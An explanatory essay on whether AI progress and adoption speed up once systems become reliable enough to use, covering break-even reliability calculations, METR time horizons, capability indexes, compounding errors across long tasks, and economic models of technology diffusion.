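# Whether AI progress speeds up sharply once systems become reliable enough to use

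## What a usability threshold is and what is claimed to follow from it

A usability threshold is the level of reliability, cost and ease at which using an AI system for a task becomes better than doing the task without it. Below that level, even an impressive system may waste its user's time, because its mistakes take up more time than its help saves. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn to predict text from a very large body of it and then, in further training, learn to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They improved at many jobs for years before it made sense to rely on them.

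People disagree about what happens once a system passes that level, and they often confuse capability with adoption. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use a technology, and how heavily they use it; diffusion is the spread of adoption over time. Some people expect both capability and adoption to speed up sharply after the threshold, while others expect steady improvement and slow diffusion. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) name two essays, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, as starkly contrasting views of AI progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies.

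### The break-even calculation

Take a task that a person does by hand in 60 minutes. With an AI system, prompting and checking take 15 minutes, and the system gets the task right with probability *p*. Suppose the user catches every failure and redoes the work by hand. The expected time is then

15 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes,

which drops below 60 as soon as *p* exceeds 25%. A system that fails seven times in ten still saves this user three minutes a task.

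Now suppose that half the failures go unnoticed at first, and that each of those takes ten hours to fix. The average failure then adds 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 600 = 330 minutes, the expected time becomes 15 + 330 × (1 − *p*), and the system saves time only above about 86% reliability. At 80%, the same model saves the first user 33 minutes per task but adds 21 minutes per task for the second.

More generally, if the task takes *H* minutes by hand, prompting and checking take *c*, and an average failure costs *F*, the threshold is

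*p\** = 1 − (*H* − *c*) / *F*.

All three quantities depend on more than the model. Someone who can do the job by hand in 20 minutes needs 75% reliability, even if every error is caught. Someone who can prompt and check in 5 minutes needs only 8%. If an undetected error wastes a hundred hours, the 86% threshold rises to 98.5%. If checking takes as long as doing the work, no level of reliability is enough. The threshold therefore depends on the task and the user, and a claim that a model "has become usable" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

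The time saved is zero at the threshold and grows smoothly as reliability rises above it. In the second case, a 90% reliable system saves 12 minutes a task and a 95% reliable one saves about 28. The user's decision can still change abruptly, because a person either hands over a given task or does not. Use rises suddenly across a whole population only if many thresholds are close together or reliability moves quickly through the range they cover.

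### Three claims that often travel together

**The adoption claim** is that steady growth in capability produces a sudden rise in use. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, argued this in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. His opening example is the digital camera, which was a niche product until its pictures roughly matched a Polaroid's. Andy Jones's essay "Horses" makes a similar argument about engines. Mollick's evidence from AI is his own experience. Earlier in 2024, he asked GPT-4 to transcribe data from an old chart and got nonsense. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it almost without error, and he decided to give such work to AI from then on. He still planned to check the results, so his decision was in effect a break-even calculation that weighed the work saved against the checking required.

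Another of his examples is Claude's "artifacts", small programs that run beside the conversation. They did less than a feature GPT-4 had offered for over a year, but they were faster and simpler to use. In the formula, this lowered *c* and therefore the threshold.

These examples show that one person can cross a threshold on one task, but not that millions of people cross theirs together. Mollick also concedes that it is harder to measure when AI has crossed a threshold than when cameras have, and that the judgment is often "a matter of experience and vibes". This weakens the argument, because a threshold that people recognise only after use has risen cannot be used to predict the rise. Measuring *H*, *c*, *F* and *p* for a particular job would make the argument testable.

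Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known doubters of a sharp speed-up. They argue that organisations change slowly even when a tool works. Proponents and doubters can both accept that adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. They disagree about whether the steep middle part takes two years or thirty.

**The jump claim** is that capability rises suddenly, with systems succeeding at many more whole tasks even before anyone changes their habits. Andrej Karpathy's remarks about coding agents that suddenly began to work mix this claim with the adoption claim. A jump on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) can easily arise while general ability improves steadily. Epoch AI, a research group, plots the expected score on each benchmark against a general index of ability. Each curve is S-shaped, and on the steep part a small gain in general ability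 produces a large gain in score.

Some people who fit the trends doubt that there is a more general leap. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted several curves to the length of task that models released from 2019 to March 2025 could complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a finite date. Nguyen and Fithian question what some of the leaps along that exponential mean, though they do not challenge the exponential itself.

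**The feedback claim** is that wider use makes later capability arrive faster. Use might bring in money, data or, most directly, AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering behind better AI systems. On automation, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of the gain at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, though METR's evidence is not decisive.

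The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, doubts a similar reading of data from OpenAI, the developer of GPT. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and had spare computing power. The two arguments could both be right, since they concern different companies and measures.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Camera sales could rise sharply even if resolution improved gradually and the extra sales did nothing to speed it up. The feedback claim doesn't require mass adoption, because a few thousand researchers using the systems inside AI companies might be enough. A steep rise in the number of users is therefore evidence for the adoption claim, but provides little evidence for or against the other two.

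### Exponential growth and acceleration

Acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale, and most confusion about it comes from not stating the scale. In each column of the table below, a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year through year 3. After that, it keeps doubling in one column, quadruples every year in another, and in the third grows eightfold in year 4 and then goes back to doubling.

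| Year | Steady exponential | Trend break | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 128 |

In plain units, the steady column gains 1, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, so its yearly gains grow. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it gains exactly one doubling a year and does not accelerate. The trend-break column does accelerate on that scale, because its slope is steeper after year 3. The discontinuity column jumps well above the earlier trend and then resumes the old slope. Both columns are at 128 in year 5, but a year later the trend-break column is at 512 and the discontinuity column is at 256, so a forecaster who mistakes one for the other will soon be far off.

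A 2026 post in Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, contains both readings. It explains the sense of constant upheaval by saying that "we keep experiencing a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks", which requires no acceleration on a logarithmic scale. It also says that several measures of AI's ability to do real work are rising faster than exponentially, which would be acceleration on that scale.

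The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its data, because tiny differences in early measurements produce very different ceilings. Early adoption figures have the same problem, so they can show that use is growing fast but are little help in predicting where it will stop.

### Three scales for the same models

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a set success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has each AI system attempt every task several times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs; AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they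 complete. Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and METR estimates GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which Ho and colleagues developed partly to detect sudden accelerations. It rates models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

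Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. With the earlier type of model, it rose by 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points is 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows sevenfold each year. Three years at this pace would add 42 points to the index and multiply the horizon more than three hundred times.

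Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on ECI, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scores 155.0. That gain is slightly smaller than the 5.5 points between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. But METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, so measured in minutes, that one release added more than all earlier AI development combined.

For its standard curve, METR assumes that the log-odds of success equal *α* − *β* log₂ *t*, where *t* is the time a task takes a human, *α* is the model's ability and *β* is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*). With *β* fixed, equal steps in *α* multiply the horizon by equal factors, so if *α* rises linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

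Neither ECI nor the time horizon is the single correct scale for AI progress. ECI's even spacing comes from the formula that links ability to scores, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not be linear in it. Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

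Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has had only its first round of training, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and one of 5% gives 3.0. The loss for the test text is the average over all its words or pieces of words. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for loss as a common measure and published OpenAI's own figures, measured on the company's code.

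The date when AI progress sped up depends on the measure used. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. ECI rose from 126 to 153 over the same period.

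Loss and capability indexes sometimes rank models in opposite orders, so rescaling the axis cannot reconcile them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the figures. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points worse than o3 even though its loss is clearly lower (0.876 against 0.902). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, ECI at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the ECI of the best such models overall.

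The time horizon comes closest to measuring what a user needs, because it ties a success rate to a size of task. But a usability threshold depends on the level of the horizon, which is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time shifts by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

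A 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. A user who can tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 will reliably complete can delegate those at once, even if each undetected error loses ten hours. A user who can't tell has a roughly 50% chance of success on each task. That is too low if prompting and checking still take 15 minutes and half the failures go undetected, because the threshold is then about 78% for a 90-minute task and 58% for a three-hour one.

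## How small gains in accuracy become large gains in finished tasks

In many long tasks, one bad step spoils the result. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a system gets a single step right. If every step carries the same risk, steps fail independently and the system never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the system's score on a test of single steps, but it raises the share of 100-step tasks the system finishes from 37% to 90%.

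### The longest task at a required success rate

Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For an accurate system, this length is close to ln(1/*s*) divided by the error rate, 1 − *p*, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can finish. The table gives the longest chain, in whole steps, for four levels of accuracy.

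| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 1,053 | 100 |

If a user needs a task to succeed 99% of the time, the longest task they can give the system is about 1/69 as long as one it completes half the time. This ratio, ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, is the same whatever the system's accuracy per step.

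*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to explain why progress can look slow on short tests. Accuracy that rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% seems to be levelling off, but each step doubles the length of task a system can complete. The paper also describes a sharp rise in task length once accuracy passes about 80%. The rise looks sharp because length is plotted against accuracy. If length is plotted against the error rate instead, with both axes logarithmic, the line is almost straight and shows no threshold at any level of accuracy. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially at a steady rate.

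Success on a task of fixed length changes quickly. As the error rate per step falls from 4% to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, success on a 100-step task rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. Two halvings of the error rate, from 2% to 0.5%, take the system from usually failing to usually succeeding, although the underlying improvement never sped up. Compounding can therefore make progress seem to jump to someone who cares about that one task, even without a jump in accuracy.

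### When one mistake leads to another

The assumption of constant accuracy is easy to test on a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete 68 turns before more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

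Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers raised the share of wrong totals in the record of past turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models handled a long record better, but wrong totals still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering maintained their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest sum that leading models of 2025 could complete in a single reply with at least 80% success. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. If an error was equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteenfold difference in length. Adding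 numbers is a narrow test, and the researchers consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Ord's half-life model

Real work rarely divides into countable steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. He assumes that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through its own actions, has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour tasks. Its half-life is one hour, which is also its 50% time horizon, METR's term for the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

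Under the model, the horizon at success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. That makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon a sixty-ninth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about 19 months after and the 99% horizon about three and a half years after. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds roughly two years.

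*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a wider gap than the factor of three implied by a constant failure rate. The two horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. This fits a steadily falling failure rate, because halving that rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

Human performance fits the model less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be only about 6%, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

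### Corrected errors and clustered errors

A system that corrects some of its mistakes can complete longer tasks, though the errors it leaves uncorrected still compound. Suppose a system makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then spoil the task, so the task can be ten times as long for the same chance of success. Raising the repair rate to 95% doubles the length again, as halving the original error rate would. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that had failed.

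If agents recovered from errors well enough, an agent that got through the start of a task would become less likely to fail as it went on. Hamilton (2026) tested for this by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*). A *κ* of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a lower value gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

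The inference is flawed because the curve compares different tasks instead of following one task through time. Imagine that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Overall success is 45% at four hours. A single constant failure rate would predict 20% at eight hours, but the mixture gives 36% because most of the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate appears to fall with task length even though it is constant on every task. Zhao (2026) proves more generally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely it measures a curve of this kind.

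Errors cluster on particular tasks, which a model fails again and again. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent given the length of the task. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. If each task had its own constant failure rate, four attempts would carry the same risk as one task four times as long, and the factor would be four.

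Zhao found no sign of a falling failure rate in the main analyses. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the evidence favours a rising one. In the second release, that result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. The result also depends on treating a long task as a short one that runs for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. A task's difficulty for AI may instead grow faster than the time it takes a person.

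The choice of curve matters little near 50% success but greatly affects estimates near 99%. For a model with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 100 seconds, while a Weibull curve with a *κ* of 0.6 implies six seconds. Ord now considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

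### Jumps that come from pass-or-fail scoring

In 2022 several research teams argued that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow, and that these gains are hard to predict from the performance of smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method could create such jumps. For example, a test might mark a five-digit answer to an arithmetic problem as correct only if every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. A score that gives credit for each correct digit would show gradual improvement.

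A sudden rise in such a score is therefore weak evidence that AI progress speeds up sharply once systems become reliable enough to use. The rise can still matter to users, but whether the system suddenly becomes more useful to them depends on how useful a partly correct result is. An invoice total with one wrong digit out of five is useless, while a report with one bad section out of five may need only an hour's editing.

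### Ordinary work, as rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence on work outside METR's technical fields. It contrasts two patterns of automation. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model goes from failing to succeeding on tasks in a narrow range of lengths. In a rising tide, success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, and better models improve slowly on short and long tasks together.

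The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. They used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write short, self-contained cases for them. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 cases. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, supplied the answers, five for each case. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told they came from AI. A 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

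Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher. About 50% matched an average worker's quality, and 27% exceeded it. Task length made surprisingly little difference to the success rate, *s*. For each tenfold increase in length, the log-odds of success, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), fell by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. The fitted curve gives 68% success on ten-minute tasks and 55% on 17-hour tasks.

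Newer models raised the curve almost evenly across task lengths, with a slope of −0.28 for the leading models of 2025 and −0.27 for those of 2023 and 2024. Larger models improved more on short tasks than on long ones. The slope also varied by occupation. It was steepest in personal care, at −0.39, and Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero in roughly half of the job families. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. If that pace continued, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

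### From 50% to 80% on the same task

METR's curve is much steeper. Mertens and colleagues fitted their own type of curve to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08. Leaving out the shortest tasks, on which models almost always succeed, barely changed the slope (−0.99).

The two sets of results can be compared by how long a user would wait for AI to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. In METR's data, the tasks AI completes half the time are four to six times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, so the horizon has to double 2 to 2.6 times. That takes 14 to 18 months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or 8 to 10 months if it doubles every four months.

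The survey's rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or 0.35 a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 80% takes 3.9 years. The 60% and 70% figures are rounded, so this estimate needs a check. Mertens and colleagues also report gains of up to 10 percentage points a year. A 10-point gain is at least 0.40 in log-odds, which would shorten the time to about three and a half years.

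| | METR's software tasks | Survey of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold duration | 1.8 to 2.3 | 0.27 |
| Gain in log-odds per year | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Time from 50% to 80% success | 14 to 18 months | 3.5 to 3.9 years |

The table uses a steeper slope for METR than −1.08 because that figure pools weak and strong models, which makes the fall look more gradual than it is for each model alone. Using −1.08 would lengthen METR's wait to about 2.4 years. In the survey, by contrast, most individual models' curves are no steeper than the pooled curve.

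In the survey, the length of task that models can complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, far faster than METR's estimate of seven months. This growth alone makes progress look rapid, but success falls so slowly with task length that a small rise in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. A slope of −0.27 implies a 50% horizon more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, so neither horizon is a good description of what a model can do. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

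Even on the steeper curve, workers have about a year between a 50% success rate and an 80% one. That is fast for an organisation that has to retrain people, but the change would be visible as it happened.

### Could the survey itself have flattened the curve?

GPT-4's screening is an obvious possible reason for the curve's flatness. It kept 11,768 of 18,786 O\*NET tasks and removed those on which a language model seemed to be of little use. If long tasks failed the screening more often because they were hard, the remaining long tasks would be unusually easy for their length, and the curve would be too flat.

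The format of the cases may matter more. Each case was about 150 words long and contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Few week-long jobs fit that format. People spend much of their time on such jobs finding information, using software and talking to colleagues, and the cases removed most of that work. Mertens and colleagues kept only cases that the raters considered realistic, and they argue that the word limit would hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. But the limit also reduces how much an answer must contain, which makes long tasks easier.

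Workers also estimated the durations themselves, most of them after reading the AI's answers. METR mostly uses the times of people who did the task, though Nguyen and Fithian note that it uses an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks. Random error in the durations flattens the curve by mixing short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, and they consider an error that large implausible.

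How large the errors must be to explain the gap depends on how much of the spread in reported durations is real. The middle 80% of reports run from half an hour to 25 hours. If the durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and random error makes up half of their variance, the true slope is about −0.54, twice the measured −0.27, and the median report is off by a factor of only two. People seem quite likely to misjudge how long a job takes by that much, so the true curve is probably steeper than the measured one. But error would explain the whole gap only if it made up three-quarters of the variance, with the median report off by a factor of about 2.4.

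The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says the horizon is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task requires. Tasks with many actions should show compounding. A long report may take a person days because reading and typing are slow, even if few of its steps depend on one another. The survey's slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only −0.29, so occupation alone cannot explain the difference. An agent that must edit files and run programs for hours can go wrong in many more ways than a model that writes one short answer. METR has found that human time predicts AI success poorly on some work, such as understanding videos.

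### Reliability measured separately from average accuracy

An average success rate does not show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails any task occasionally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases. The Princeton team behind it includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They measured whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures do.

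The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five attempts, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models broke the rules of their task much less often than earlier ones.

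Some of this apparent stagnation comes from how the scores work. For each task, the consistency score is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successful attempts. A model scores 0.36 whether it succeeds in one of five attempts or four of five, so it can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding without any change in its consistency score. Two of the three robustness measures were also near their maximum for most models, which left little room for gains. The low consistency need not conflict with the 83% agreement in METR's data, because that data includes many weak models on tasks far too hard for them and strong models on tasks that are trivial for them.

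Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. On GAIA, though, their confidence separates successes from failures no better than before, and in some recent models it does so less well. A model that gave 80% confidence to every answer could be perfectly calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check.

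*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, and adds that systems that act on the outside world also need tests of how well they recover. Rabanser and colleagues argue that more autonomous systems should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it runs unattended. They say coding assistants have been widely adopted, despite being far from perfectly reliable, because people review their work.

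## How a good-enough technology spreads, in models and in past data

As an AI system improves, it becomes good enough for people who review its work before it becomes good enough for people who need it to run unattended. The speed of adoption depends on how much users differ in the quality they need. Economists often build diffusion models on this idea, while researchers in marketing and sociology more often start from the observation that people copy one another. Either idea alone can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, but they lead to different expectations about what happens once a technology is good enough.

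### Users with different requirements

In the threshold model, which economists also call the probit model, each user requires a minimum quality and adopts as soon as the technology exceeds it. Suppose that quality starts at *Q*₀ and grows exponentially at rate *g*, and that users' requirements are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median requirement is *M* and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms) is *σ*, the share of users who have adopted by time *t* is

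Φ((ln *Q*₀ + *gt* − ln *M*) / *σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. This share is 10% at *z* = −1.28 and 90% at *z* = 1.28. Between those points *gt* has to grow by 2.56*σ*, so the climb from 10% to 90% adoption takes

2.56 × *σ* / *g* years.

If quality doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adoption then takes 1.8 years to rise from 10% to 90% with a spread of 0.5, and 7.4 years with a spread of 2. The user at the 90% mark demands 3.6 times as much quality as the user at the 10% mark with the narrow spread, and about 170 times as much with the wide one. At its fastest, adoption rises by 55 percentage points a year with the narrow spread and 14 with the wide one, even though quality improves at the same steady rate on a logarithmic scale in both cases.

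The earlier break-even example suggests how far apart users' reliability thresholds can be. The user who caught every error needed 25% reliability, and the one who missed half of them needed about 86%. Expressed as odds of success, the second threshold is 19 times the first. If log-odds rise by 0.9 to 1.2 a year, as they do on METR's software tasks, the system reaches the second threshold roughly two and a half to three and a quarter years after the first. If they rise by 0.35 to 0.40 a year, as in the survey of workers, the gap is seven to eight and a half years. These two users differ only in how many errors they catch. The thresholds of users who also differ in skill, pay and access to good data will be further apart.

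Users can also cross their thresholds without any improvement in the technology. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2020) reviews evidence that rising wages did much to spread tractors on American farms by making horse teams more expensive to run. It also describes a model by Chen in which modern farm equipment has a fixed cost that only larger farms can recover. As the equipment gets cheaper, progressively smaller farms buy it. In Chen's American data, larger farms did adopt first, as the model predicts.

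### Users who learn from one another

The alternative is an epidemic model, in which people adopt after hearing about a product from others. Marketing researchers mostly use the version that Frank Bass published in 1969. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, then

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

Here *p* is the yearly rate at which people adopt because of advertising, news and other outside influences, and *q* is the strength of influence from existing users. The last factor, 1 − *F*, is the share of people still left to persuade. Starting from zero, the solution is

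*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)).

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications and found averages of 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With those values, adoption reaches 10% of eventual users after 2.3 years and takes another 9.5 years to reach 90%. New adoptions peak after about six years, when 46% of eventual users have the product.

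The parameter *p* mainly affects how long adoption takes to get going, while *q* mainly affects how fast it then climbs. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, gives a mean *p* of only 0.001 for developed countries. Using that value and keeping *q* at 0.38 delays the 10% mark from 2.3 years to almost ten, but lengthens the climb from 10% to 90% only from 9.5 years to 11.5. A long, slow start is therefore a poor guide to how steep the curve will be later.

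Suppose a technology becomes worthwhile for everyone on the same day, and people adopt it at their own pace without influencing one another. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, proves that adoption is then fastest at the start and slows from there, whatever the mix of quick and slow people, so this kind of delay cannot produce an S-curve.

### Critical mass

Some products are of little use until other people have them. Suppose 100 colleagues are considering a new messaging tool. Eight would use it even if nobody else did, four more would join once it had eight users, and the remaining 88 would join once it had 15. Adoption stops at 12. If an improved version persuades three of the 88 to start without waiting, the tool starts with 11 users, grows to 15, and then reaches all 100.

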